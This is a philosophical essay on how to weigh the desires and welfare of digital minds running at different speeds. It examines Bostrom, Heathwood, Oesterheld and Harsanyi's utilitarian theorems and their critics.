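In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom argues that how long someone holds a desire matters. He imagines a wall that someone will paint after everyone who cares about its colour is dead. Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice wants the wall to be yellow throughout her life. Bob spends his first hour wanting it to be blue and his second wanting it to be green. The three desires are equally strong and well informed.

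If each desire counts once, however long it lasts, the three colours tie. Bostrom thinks this is unfair to Alice, because yellow would give her everything she wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half. One could reply that Bob has two full desires and so can gain twice as much as Alice, but then he would get extra weight just by changing his mind. If his favourite shade drifted smoothly from blue to green, he would have infinitely many desires, enough to outweigh a thousand people like Alice.

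Another possible rule is that only a person's latest desire counts, which makes green as good as yellow. Bostrom objects that, under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of a distant person's desires is the latest, so you could escape an obligation by travelling fast enough. This objection doesn't help us choose between clock time and subjective time, since all observers agree on the reading of a clock that travels beside the mind.

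Bostrom's own rule divides each life into one-minute segments of subjective time and gives every segment's desires equal weight. Yellow then gets 120 units, and blue and green get 60 each. Other things being equal, a desire counts in proportion to how long someone holds it. Bostrom accepts that a sailor's lifelong wish for a burial at sea could outweigh his wish, in his last week, to lie beside his family. He adds that in real cases the later wish is often better informed, and we have practical reasons to let people change their minds.

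Alice and Bob live equally long, so their case doesn't show how to weigh lives of different lengths. Bostrom therefore compares Alice with 120 people who live for one minute each, one after another, and all want the wall painted different colours. His rule gives Alice's desire 120 times the weight of any of theirs. Painting the wall in the first person's colour would satisfy someone for a minute and nobody afterwards. Painting it yellow, as Alice wants, would do equally well in that minute and better in the rest. He denies that this treats Alice as more important, since people who live longer also eat more bread over their lives, because they need feeding on more days.

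That argument gives no reason to favour Quick, because Quick and Slow live through the same calendar year. Whether the wall is in Quick's favourite colour or Slow's, one of them has a satisfied desire at every moment of the year. The argument favours Quick only if we already count a calendar year of Quick's wanting as longer than a calendar year of Slow's.

Bostrom also mentions in a footnote that one could divide a desire's weight by the length of the person's life. Yellow would still win in the original case, because Alice wanted it for her whole life and Bob wanted each of his colours for half of his life. But Slow and Quick would tie. Bostrom doesn't develop this option because he thinks it addresses a different issue from the role of time.

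### Desires on pause

Bostrom's argument for subjective time resembles the case of the emulation frozen during a headache. If clock time counted, a frozen emulation's desires would gain weight throughout the pause. Someone who wanted to be king could likewise sleep dreamlessly for many millennia, until his desire outweighed everyone else's desire not to be ruled by him. Bostrom then says that a slow emulation is equivalent to a fast one that pauses between clock cycles. If pauses add no weight, Quick's desire should count a thousand times as much as Slow's over the same calendar year.

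Someone who prefers clock time could again leave out the pauses. This works against Bostrom if the slow emulation has fewer circuits rather than a slower clock, because its circuits would always be busy simulating one neuron or another. But each simulated neuron would still spend most of its time waiting for its turn. It would be odd if a desire counted for more because the neurons waited at different times rather than all at once, so Bostrom's argument seems to survive.

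It is less clear which desires the argument covers. Most desires are latent most of the time, meaning the person has them without being conscious of them. Bostrom's view implies that latent desires carry no weight during dreamless sleep, when no subjective time passes. If they counted during dreams, a man's latent desire to visit the moon would gain weight while he dreamed about chess. Bostrom finds this implausible and leans towards counting only conscious desires.

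Speed alone would then not determine how much Quick's desire counts. If Quick thinks about the wall for one subjective hour during the calendar year and Slow thinks about it for ten, Slow's desire would count ten times as much. Bostrom admits that some readers may now suspect that the experiences matter rather than the desires. Readers who conclude this still have to resolve the dispute about felt duration.

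### Wanting and getting at the same time

Philosophers who have never considered fast minds also disagree about duration, because they disagree about when a satisfied desire benefits someone. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, holds that it benefits you at every time you have the desire, even if what you want happens later. If you spend 2010 wanting to climb Everest and climb it in 2012, the climb makes you better off in 2010. On this view, longer-held desires matter more because they affect your welfare at more times.

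*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) counts a desire as satisfied only if you still have the desire when you get what you want. The benefit depends on how strong the desire is and how long you have it while also having what you want, not on how long you wanted it beforehand. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) gives the example of someone who has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party but, a week before, comes to want easy listening instead. On this view, playing rock and roll would do him no good. Dorsey objects that if a desire can benefit us when it is fulfilled far away and out of sight, it seems arbitrary to deny that it can benefit us when it is fulfilled at a time when we don't have it.

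Neither says whether to measure by the clock or by subjective time. Heathwood suggests treating desires as events that last an instant or a very brief interval, but we would still have to decide whether a brief interval for Quick is as long as one for Slow.

Suppose Slow wants a wall to be yellow for the whole calendar year, and Quick equally strongly wants it to be blue for the whole year. Someone paints it halfway through the year, and the colour stays. The table shows how much each mind would gain from getting its own colour. None of the three philosophers makes this comparison, and Bostrom would use only the last column.

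| What counts | Slow | Quick, by the clock | Quick, in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each desire once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time spent wanting (Bostrom, Dorsey) | 1 | 1 | 1000 |
| Time spent wanting and getting together (Heathwood) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Share of life spent wanting (Bostrom's footnote) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the painter arrives after both minds have ceased to exist, neither gains anything on Heathwood's rule, and the other rows stay the same.

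Now suppose that each mind forms a new desire every subjective hour, gets what it wants immediately and loses the desire when the hour ends. Slow has 8,760 such desires in a year, and Quick has 8.76 million, each lasting 3.6 seconds by the clock. Quick still gains a thousand times as much as Slow measured by subjective time, and the same amount measured by the clock or by share of life. But if each desire counts once, however long it lasts, Quick now gains a thousand times as much as Slow, whereas the two gained the same amount when their desires were lasting. So speed can affect the total even if duration doesn't matter.

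Counting each desire once would also be easy to exploit. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a particular red button at least once. A designer could make a mind adopt and drop such desires every millisecond. Weighting desires by duration removes the benefit of replacing them more often, though the mind would still gain from running faster if duration is measured in subjective time.

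Desires about one's own future complicate the comparison between one fast mind and many slow ones. Bostrom notes that satisfying a person late in life also satisfies their earlier desires that their later life go well. On his view, this makes extra years for an existing person better than the same number of equally good years for a new one. By the same reasoning, Quick's thousand subjective years would be worth more than one year each for a thousand minds like Slow, because Quick's good later years would also satisfy desires Quick had in many earlier years. This extra value levels off if people care exponentially less about the more distant future. At a discount rate of a few per cent a year, Bostrom expects that to happen after roughly a human lifespan.

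### A formal sum over time steps

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, gives a precise formula that we can test for speed. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose states change in discrete steps according to a fixed rule. It has no built-in agents, so he considers every pattern on every finite set of cells and asks what goal the pattern seems to have. The answer is a probability for each possible utility function. It is higher if the pattern is unusually good at maximising that function, and if the function is simple to describe. Total welfare is then

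W = Σᵢ Σₓ Σᵤ P(*u* | *x*, *i*) × *u*(*h*)

where *i* is a time step of the world, *x* is a pattern that exists at that step, *u* is a utility function and *h* is the world's entire history.

Suppose a mind lives for *N* steps and wants only that a certain wall be yellow, which it is. Assume that at each step its pattern has the same probability *p* of having this goal, and that the history gets the value *v*. The mind adds *N* × *p* × *v* to the total. If the same life runs at half speed, it takes 2*N* steps and adds 2*N* × *p* × *v*. So the slower life does count twice as much, although the mind has the same thoughts and the wall is the same colour. (The calculation is a derivation from Oesterheld's formula; he doesn't discuss speed.)

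This happens because *u* already gives the value of the whole history, and the formula adds that full value again at every step at which the mind exists. In effect, Oesterheld divides lives into segments as Bostrom does, but uses steps of the world instead of subjective minutes. Slow and Quick exist for the same number of steps in a calendar year, so they have equal influence if everything else is the same.

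Two other features of the formula could favour Quick. A faster mind may be better at achieving its goal, which would raise *p*. But *p* cannot exceed 1, so a higher *p* could make up for a thousandfold difference in speed only if Slow's *p* were at most 0.001. Quick may also need more hardware, which would contain more patterns to count. It would be strange to rely on either effect to give speed its proper weight.

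A frozen emulation is a harder case for Oesterheld's formula. Its pattern still exists at every step, and if someone will restart it later, it may still be well suited to achieving its goal. Its desires could then gain weight during the pause, which is the result Bostrom calls absurd. Multiplying each term by the mind's speed factor might fix this, but the automaton has no subjective time, so we would first need a rule for deciding which patterns at successive steps belong to the same mind and how fast that mind is running.

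### Achievement and knowledge

On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whatever they feel or want. Shulman and Bostrom mention knowledge, achievement and friendship among the usual examples. They cite an account by Hurka and Tasioulas on which the best achievements reach difficult goals through plans with many layers of smaller plans. That account doesn't depend on how long the work takes, so if Slow proves a theorem in a year and Quick proves it by the same route in under nine hours, they have achieved the same thing.

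Quick can still achieve more in a year. It could also finish a project that takes one mind a thousand subjective years. A thousand minds like Slow would have to divide that work, so none of them would have carried out the whole plan. The thousand minds may do better than Quick when the good is knowledge. If they all learn the same important truth, each of them has that good, whereas Quick gains little by learning it again.

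Someone could hold that knowledge benefits us for as long as we have it, and then we would have to choose whether to measure that duration in clock time or subjective time. But even if we chose subjective time, Quick might not get a thousand times as much of these goods in a year, because some depend on things Quick can't speed up. A friendship with a human can develop only as fast as the human does, and if an experiment takes a month, Quick has to wait 83 subjective years for the result.

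## What do Harsanyi's theorems prove about the weights?

Theories of welfare differ on how much Quick gains from a good calendar year. In the 1950s Harsanyi proved two theorems without assuming any such theory. He started from rankings of gambles and concluded that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorems don't determine how heavily to weight Quick, though, and the proofs show why.

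### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem connects how good gambles are for each individual with how good they are overall. Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, follow the philosopher John Broome in reading the theorem as about value.

The theorem assumes that each individual's ranking and the overall ranking obey expected-utility theory. In such a ranking, any two gambles can be compared, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Giving two gambles the same extra chance of some third result never reverses their order, and no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

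The overall ranking must also respect unanimity. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the strong Pareto condition. It follows that the overall value of any gamble *p* is

W(*p*) = w₁U₁(*p*) + … + wₙUₙ(*p*) + *c*

where Uᵢ(*p*) is the expected utility of individual *i*, every weight is positive, and the constant *c* makes no difference to the ranking.

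Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people, and their proof also works for Slow and Quick. We scale each mind's utilities so that its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. Let V(*a*, *b*) be the overall value of an outcome with utility *a* for Slow and *b* for Quick, scaled so that V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Slow *a* and Quick *b*, while tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Slow *a* and Quick 0, while tails gives Slow 0 and Quick *b*. Slow has an even chance of *a* either way, and Quick has an even chance of *b* either way. The tosses are equally good for each mind, so they must be equally good overall:

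½V(*a*, *b*) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(*a*, 0) + ½V(0, *b*)

Since V(0, 0) is 0, V(*a*, *b*) = V(*a*, 0) + V(0, *b*). That is why the theorem gives a sum.

The weights come from the meaning of the utility numbers. A utility of *a* means that the outcome is exactly as good for Slow as a gamble with probability *a* of Slow's best outcome and otherwise the worst. If Quick gets 0 in either case, unanimity makes the two equally good overall, so V(*a*, 0) = *a* × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Quick, which gives

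V(*a*, *b*) = *a* × V(1, 0) + *b* × V(0, 1)

Slow's weight is therefore V(1, 0), the overall value of giving Slow its best outcome and Quick its worst. Whoever supplies the overall ranking has already decided that value, and the proof doesn't calculate it.

Harsanyi's original version used a weaker Pareto condition, which requires only that gambles equally good for everyone be equally good overall. The steps above use no stronger Pareto condition, so this one is enough to derive a weighted sum. But it allows zero weights and negative weights, which would count a benefit to Quick as a loss. The strong condition excludes both. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) helps Quick and leaves Slow as before, so V(0, 1) must be greater than 0.

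The proof also assumes that we can vary Slow's outcome and Quick's outcome independently. Harsanyi relied on this assumption but did not state it until 1992. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark 2024) requires only that, for each individual, some pair of gambles makes a difference to that individual and to nobody else. Under this requirement, only one set of weights fits the overall ranking once we have chosen everyone's utility scale. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015) gives the general condition for unique weights, which is that no individual's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

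Duplicates can fail that condition. If Slow and Quick cared only about the colour of one wall and wanted the same colour, their utility functions would be the same. Weights of ½ and ½ would then give the same overall ranking as weights of 2 and −1. This doesn't matter, because two minds that agree about everything have no competing interests to weigh. In what follows, each has interests of its own, such as avoiding its own headaches.

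### The impartial-observer theorem

Harsanyi's other theorem, from 1953, starts with an observer who has to rank outcomes without knowing whose life they will have. The economist William Vickrey had proposed a similar observer in 1945, but one who kept their own tastes and was ignorant only of their income. Harsanyi's observer takes on the tastes of whoever they turn out to be. Harsanyi set out the argument formally in 1977, and Mongin (2001) reconstructed it in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* to show exactly what it assumes.

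The observer compares combinations such as (*x*, Slow), which means living as Slow, with Slow's tastes, in outcome *x*. To the observer, each outcome is a gamble with an equal chance of being each of the *n* individuals. If the observer obeys expected-utility theory and *v* is their utility function, then

W(*x*) = (1/*n*) × [*v*(*x*, 1) + … + *v*(*x*, *n*)]

The factor 1/*n* comes entirely from the equal chance. So far, though, the formula contains only the observer's utilities. Harsanyi connects them to everyone else's with what he calls the principle of acceptance: an observer who is sure of being a particular person ranks gambles just as that person does. Two expected-utility functions that represent the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit, so for each individual *j*

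*v*(*x*, *j*) = *k*ⱼUⱼ(*x*) + *d*ⱼ

where *k*ⱼ is a positive number. Substituting this into the first formula gives the average of everyone's utilities after we have converted them to the observer's scale.

The numbers *k*ⱼ put everyone's utilities on a common scale, and they depend on how the observer compares one life with another. If Slow's and Quick's own utilities each run from 0 to 1, the *k* for each is the gap on the observer's scale between living as that mind in its best outcome and in its worst. An observer who thinks that Quick has a thousand times as much at stake in a year will make Quick's *k* a thousand times as large as Slow's, and one who measures lives by clock time may make the two equal. The principle of acceptance permits both choices, because it covers only cases in which the observer is sure whose life they will have.

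So two observers can each assume an equal chance of being Slow or Quick and still disagree about whom to help. Suppose one outcome is best for Slow and worst for Quick, a second is best for Quick and worst for Slow, and both worst outcomes count as 0. An observer who sets *k* at 1 for Slow and 1000 for Quick values the first outcome at 0.5 and the second at 500. An observer who sets *k* at 1 for both values the two outcomes equally.

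### Moving a weight into the utility function

Neither theorem can tell a large weight from a large utility. For any positive number *c*,

*a* × *u* = (*a*/*c*) × (*c* × *u*)

Suppose Quick's utilities run from 0 to 1 and Quick's weight is 1000. If we take *c* = 1000, Quick's utilities run from 0 to 1000, Quick's weight is 1, and every gamble has the same total as before. Both descriptions are correct because an expected-utility function has no natural unit, so we can always choose scales on which everyone's weight is 1.

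Changing the utility scales does not change the overall ranking. If the ranking counts curing Quick's headache as much as curing a thousand equal headaches in minds like Slow, it does so whichever scales we use. Karni and Weymark explain that the ratio of two weights shows how the person doing the ranking converts one individual's gains into another's, but the value of that ratio depends on the scales.

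Philosophers have disagreed about where the comparison between individuals comes from. Broome argued in 1987 that the aggregation theorem assumes such comparisons are possible, while Richard Jeffrey had claimed that we can derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. The proof supports this reading, since it compares only the overall values V(1, 0) and V(0, 1), never Slow's *a* with Quick's *b*.

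Harsanyi also used a theorem by Marcus Fleming that involves no gambles, but it doesn't help us find the weights. It measures everyone's utility by counting improvements that are morally as important as some standard improvement for one person. To use this measure, we would already have to know how important an improvement for Quick is.

### A sped-up duplicate

Suppose Quick is a sped-up duplicate of Slow and makes the same choices when offered the same gambles. Slow is indifferent between a mild headache for an hour and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of an hour's migraine and a 90 per cent chance of no pain. Quick is indifferent between the same options for itself. If a migraine has utility 0 and no pain has utility 1, a mild headache has utility 0.9 for both.

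These choices are compatible with either measure of time. If subjective time counts, a clock hour of any pain is a thousand times worse for Quick than for Slow, but multiplying all of Quick's stakes by a thousand doesn't change its choices between gambles. If clock time counts, the stakes are equal, and the choices are the same.

Suppose there is one dose of a drug that would cure either mind's migraine. Any ranking that adds the two minds' expected utilities with positive weights obeys expected-utility theory. It also satisfies the strong Pareto condition, because the sum rises whenever one mind gains and the other doesn't lose. All the rankings in this table therefore meet every assumption of the aggregation theorem.

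| Quick's weight (Slow's is 1) | Value of curing Slow | Value of curing Quick | Who gets the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 1000 | 1 | 1000 | Quick |
| 1/1000 | 1 | 0.001 | Slow |

Harsanyi's assumptions don't involve speed, so nothing in his theorem distinguishes two minds whose choices match, though he didn't write about fast minds himself. Anyone who wants to give Quick more or less weight because of its speed needs a separate argument.

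We would learn more from choices about speed itself. Suppose Slow could move to faster hardware. Suppose also that it was indifferent between a good year at human speed and a gamble that gave it one chance in a thousand of a good year at *s* = 1000 and otherwise left it frozen for the year. If a frozen year has a utility of 0 and a good year at human speed has a utility of 1, the fast year has a utility of 1000. A mind convinced that only clock time matters would give the fast year a utility of 1.

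If Quick makes the same choices as Slow, we could put both minds on one scale by assuming that a frozen year is as good for Quick as for Slow, and that the same is true of a year at human speed. This assumption is plausible for duplicates, but it is a comparison between minds, which the theorem doesn't provide. The choices might also reflect Slow's attitude to long odds rather than how much more welfare the fast year contains.

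### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism, and John Weymark later developed the objection. Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi's utilities represent rankings of gambles, and a mind's utility could rise with its welfare without rising in proportion.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with utility equal to the square root of welfare. If we add welfare, giving two people five units each is as good as giving one of them ten and the other none. If we add utilities instead, the equal division is better, because its total is 2√5 ≈ 4.5 rather than √10 ≈ 3.2. Adding these utilities is therefore prioritarian, meaning it gives extra importance to benefits for people who are worse off.

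The difference is especially large when one mind has a thousand times as much welfare as another. The earlier resource could either raise Quick's welfare rate by one per cent or double Slow's, and Quick got it when we added welfare in subjective time. If utility is the square root of welfare, Quick's rise from 1000 to 1010 adds only about 0.16 and Slow's rise from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41, so Slow gets the resource. If utility is the square of welfare, Quick's gain is 20,100 and Slow's is only 3, so Quick gets it. These figures apply Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's kind of example to the earlier case. Who gets the resource depends on the shape of the utility function, even though both minds have a weight of 1 throughout and we have assumed that subjective time counts.

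Harsanyi's defenders need a reason to think that utility is proportional to welfare, apart from the choice of zero point. This would follow if one gamble were better for someone than another exactly when it gave them more expected welfare, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that a guaranteed life of a thousand good years is no better than an even chance of two thousand good years or a life with no welfare. Broome admits that this looks implausible at first.

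Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. If welfare is comparable and it makes no moral difference who has which amount, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone. They think risk neutrality then stands out because it is symmetrical. But moderate caution could also be correct for everyone, and many people would find it more sensible than staking a thousand good years on a coin toss.

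Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a different defence of Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably had no exact meaning when people used them to compare the sizes of benefits. Similarly, the claim that one box is twice the size of another could refer to volume, side length or face area. If "well-being" was inexact in this way, she argues, there was no fact about whether utility matched the utilitarians' quantity, and Harsanyi was entitled to make that quantity precise using gambles. Sen, by contrast, believed that we can judge the size of welfare differences by introspection.

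Greaves's reply seems less convincing for minds that differ only in how long they live. It is natural to say that one life contains a thousand times as much welfare as another if it contains a thousand subjective years, each as good as the other life's single year. Someone who accepts that measure can reasonably ask whether Harsanyi's utilities match it. She could answer that this measure is also just one way of making a vague word precise, but then we would have to choose between the ways, and the choice matters a great deal for Quick.

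Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with a proof. They start with a classical utilitarian who has comparable welfare figures for everyone and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while obeying expected-utility theory and respecting unanimity. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Total welfare and this weighted sum therefore rank riskless outcomes identically. If individuals' welfare levels can vary independently enough, this is possible only if each person's utility is a linear function of their welfare. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

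The assumption about gambles is the controversial step, as our own example shows. Suppose each mind's utility is the square root of its welfare. One option gives both minds 4 units of welfare. The other is a coin toss that gives one mind 10 units and the other nothing. Total welfare is 10 however the coin lands, but only 8 under the certain option, so a utilitarian who obeys expected-utility theory must prefer the toss. Yet both minds prefer the certain option, because it gives each of them a utility of 2, while the toss gives each an expected utility of about 1.6.

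So if Sen is right that utility can curve in this way, a utilitarian must give up either expected-utility theory or unanimity about gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that people reject these conditions, but treat that as a separate objection from Sen's. Their result also does not settle the question about speed, because it requires welfare figures that already include the amount of welfare in Quick's year, and it allows the weights to be unequal. Greaves likewise accepts that, even if utility measures welfare within each life, Harsanyi has established only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

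### Observers who disagree

Mongin's criticism of the observer theorem is that it doesn't lead from impartiality to equal weights. Harsanyi understands an impartial judgement as one made in ignorance of who one is, and he represents ignorance by equal probabilities. But many people who use probabilities to represent belief deny that ignorance requires them to be equal. One could defend the equal chance as a way of treating everyone equally, but Mongin objects that this assumes much of what the theorem was supposed to prove. (Whether the chance of being Quick should depend on Quick's speed is a separate question.)

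Even with equal chances, each person's weight is 1/*n* only if we use the utility scales that the observer's comparisons provide. If we stretched one person's scale and not the others', the weights would change but the observer's ranking would not. Mongin also points out that different observers may provide different scales. In his version of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, light-hearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be the banker. They disagree about which life is better to have, even though each knows exactly what the other's life is like, including the other's worries and tastes.

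Harsanyi thought that such disagreements would disappear if everyone knew the psychological laws that explain people's tastes. Mongin replies that those laws could at most let all observers predict how satisfied the banker and the shoemaker would be. An observer can predict that someone will be satisfied without preferring to be that person. The theorem therefore gives each observer their own weighted sum but does not guarantee that the sums agree.

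This disagreement is easy to imagine with fast minds. Two observers could know everything about Slow and Quick, including every thought each will have. One might much prefer a thousand subjective years as Quick, while the other might see little advantage in living them within a single calendar year. Each observer would have a consistent scale, but they would give Quick very different weights.

Mongin's version of the theorem does fix the weights for a given observer. The observer ranks gambles with stated chances of being each person, which reveals the observer's utilities, and also ranks social outcomes with no stated chances. If the two rankings fit together as Mongin requires, comparing them reveals the probability the observer implicitly assigns to being each person. These probabilities become the weights, and they will usually be unequal and differ between observers.

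Harsanyi also applies expected-utility theory in the same way to gambles over who one will be and gambles over what will happen to a particular person. Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra (2010) treat the two kinds of gamble separately. An observer might accept a gamble about what happens to Slow because Slow would accept it, but be more cautious about a gamble between being Slow and being Quick. Fleurbaey and Mongin list Grant and his coauthors among those who have explored weighted utilitarianism through the observer theorem.

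Such an observer could apply a curved function, such as a square root, to each life's utility before averaging. Suppose a good year has a utility of 1 as Slow and 1000 as Quick. With the square root, Quick's year would count for about 32 times as much as Slow's instead of 1000 times. Harsanyi's formula rests on the moral assumption that we should be no more cautious about who we turn out to be than about what happens to us.

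### Attempts to fix the weights

The most direct solution is to add a principle of impartiality. Suppose we can already compare welfare, and two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone's utility must then depend on welfare in the same way. Having Slow at level *x* and Quick at level *y* is as good as the reverse, so

U_Slow(*x*) + U_Quick(*y*) = U_Slow(*y*) + U_Quick(*x*)

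Holding *x* fixed, Quick's utility at any level *y* equals Slow's utility at that level plus a constant, so neither mind has extra weight. But to use this result, we have to know Quick's level of welfare, which depends on how we measure time.

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Broome suggests using Bernoulli's hypothesis to define amounts of welfare where they had no clear meaning before. One improvement would be twice as large as another if it counted twice as much in gambles. This makes comparisons within Quick's life precise, but a definition based on Quick's gambles alone gives Quick's welfare its own unit. If we take the unit from the overall ranking instead, everyone's weight is automatically 1, and the effect of speed moves from Quick's weight to the size of Quick's utilities.

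Other ways of measuring welfare have the same problem with speed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method from health economics in which people say how many years in a mediocre state are as good as one year in a good state. Quick would give the same answer as Slow, because all of Quick's years run at the same speed and the factor of a thousand cancels. Another method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that someone can notice, and at any moment it gives duplicates the same count.

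Although neuron firing is a physical quantity, a scale based on how often neurons fire would still require someone to choose between clock seconds and subjective seconds. Quick's simulated neurons fire a thousand times as often as Slow's per clock second, but equally often per subjective second.

Karni and Weymark fix the weights without measuring welfare independently. They set each individual's worst possible outcome to 0 and best to 1, and measure the strength of a preference by the difference in utility on that scale. They then assume, as an axiom, that two gambles are equally good overall if two individuals have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

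The proof is short. Suppose replacing one gamble with another raises Slow's utility by *d* and lowers Quick's by *d*. The change makes no difference overall, so

(Slow's weight × *d*) − (Quick's weight × *d*) = 0

and the weights are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of individuals. The resulting rule, relative utilitarianism, ranks gambles by the sum of utilities on these 0-to-1 scales.

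For duplicates with matching best and worst outcomes, relative utilitarianism gives Quick's whole calendar year the same importance as Slow's. Counting by the clock does the same, but Karni and Weymark have a different reason. They acknowledge that their rule treats everyone as equally capable of welfare even if they are not. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that Quick's speed is morally irrelevant, because the rule would give no weight to Quick's extra capacity even if Quick could suffer a thousand times as much as Slow in a year.

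The rule also makes an individual's influence depend on which outcomes are possible. Suppose a year of headaches is the worst thing that could happen to either mind and a year without pain is the best. Preventing the headaches then has a value of 1 for each. Now add a possible year of torture for Quick alone, which, judging by Quick's choices between gambles, is nine times as far below the headaches as the headaches are below no pain. On the new scale torture is 0, the headaches are 0.9 and no pain is 1. Preventing Quick's headaches is now worth only 0.1, although they are exactly as bad as before. (The example follows from Karni and Weymark's definition; they don't give it.)

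Instead of adding a new assumption, Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* drops Harsanyi's assumption that the overall ranking always follows expected-utility theory, and lets it depart from the theory when individuals' interests conflict. One reason for allowing this is an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. If curing Slow's migraine and curing Quick's are equally good, expected-utility theory implies that tossing a coin for the drug is no better than giving it straight to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss could be better because it is fairer.

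Mononen considers rules that allow a range of possible weights and value each option by the lowest weighted sum in that range. With two minds and weights between ¼ and ¾ that add up to 1, the lowest sum always puts ¾ on the mind that is worse off:

W = ¾ × (lower utility) + ¼ × (higher utility)

The extra weight now passes from one mind to the other at the point where the rule treats them as equally well off, so rescaling can no longer hide the comparison between them. Mononen proves that for rules of this kind, given enough variety in the possible outcomes, the overall ranking determines both the weights and the common scale as long as every transfer of utility between individuals would make a difference in some situation. An ordinary weighted sum is the exception, because some transfers cancel out exactly in every situation.

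We could apply the result to Slow and Quick to find out how someone measures time. Suppose Slow has a welfare rate of 1 per subjective year and utility equals welfare. Over a calendar year, someone who counts subjective time will regard the two minds as equally well off when Quick's rate is 0.001 per subjective year, while someone who counts clock time will do so when it is 1. We could therefore tell which measure someone uses by raising Quick's rate and seeing when they stop giving Quick priority. This wouldn't tell us whether they are right to use that measure.

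The method also works only if the priority switches between Quick and Slow somewhere among the possible outcomes. If Quick is always better off than Slow on the scale someone uses, Slow always has a weight of ¾, and the ranking looks like an ordinary weighted sum. For someone who counts subjective time, this would happen whenever Quick's life was even moderately good. We then couldn't separate the weights from the utilities in the cases where Quick's speed makes the most difference.

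## Should speed enter as welfare, as a weight, or as the chance of being someone?

Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being Slow or Quick. Someone who believes that Quick's year lasts a thousand times as long as Slow's might object that the observer should be a thousand times as likely to be Quick. So speed could affect the observer's chance of being each mind, as well as the amount of welfare in a year and the weight we give it.

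Suppose the observer has a chance *p* of being each mind, gives that mind a weight *w*, and receives an amount of welfare *U* if they turn out to be that mind. The value of an outcome is then

V = p_Slow × w_Slow × U_Slow + p_Quick × w_Quick × U_Quick

If both minds have the same welfare rate per subjective year, Quick's influence relative to Slow's is

(p_Quick / p_Slow) × (w_Quick / w_Slow) × (U_Quick / U_Slow)

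Speed can make any of these three ratios 1000 instead of 1. It is also arithmetically possible to change two of them, or all three.

### Counting a long year twice

Suppose Slow and Quick each exist for one calendar year, in which Slow lives 1 subjective year and Quick lives 1000. Both have a weight of 1 and a welfare rate of 1 per subjective year. An observer with an equal chance of being either, who measures lifetime welfare in subjective time, expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 1000 = 500.5. Raising Slow's welfare rate by one per cent would add 0.005 to this expectation, and raising Quick's by one per cent would add 5, so Quick has 1000 times as much influence on it as Slow.

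A second observer draws one subjective moment at random from the two lives and receives only the welfare in that moment. Quick's life contains a thousand times as many moments as Slow's, so the observer has a 1000/1001 chance of drawing one of Quick's and a 1/1001 chance of drawing one of Slow's. The moments are equally good, so the ratio of Slow's influence to Quick's is again 1 to 1000.

A third observer draws a moment in the same way but then receives the lifetime welfare of the mind that moment belongs to. Quick is a thousand times as likely to be drawn, and its lifetime welfare is a thousand times as large, so the ratio of influence is 1 to a million in Quick's favor. Giving Quick an extra weight of 1000 would raise the ratio to 1 to a billion.

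The third observer has made a mistake that is easier to see with two humans. Suppose one person lives for 40 years and another for 80, and all their years are equally good. An observer who draws moments is twice as likely to land in the longer life. If they then receive the welfare of that whole life, they also get twice as much, so the longer life counts four times as much as the shorter one, even though it contains only twice as many good years. The observer should receive only the welfare of the moment they draw. If they receive the whole life's welfare, the same headache counts once for every moment that could be drawn from that life, much as Oesterheld's formula adds the value of the whole history again at every time step.

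Readers of Schukraft's work on animals noticed a similar danger with weights. In a forum discussion, one of them argued that an animal shouldn't get extra moral weight for experiencing more subjective time when its welfare already accumulates over that time. The reader proposed replacing clock time with subjective time and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged. Schukraft agreed that having more welfare doesn't make an individual's welfare worth more, but he thought a species with faster experience could have a greater capacity for welfare over a lifetime, which would be a reason to favour lifelong improvements for it. The two positions are compatible, provided the greater capacity isn't multiplied by a longer subjective lifetime.

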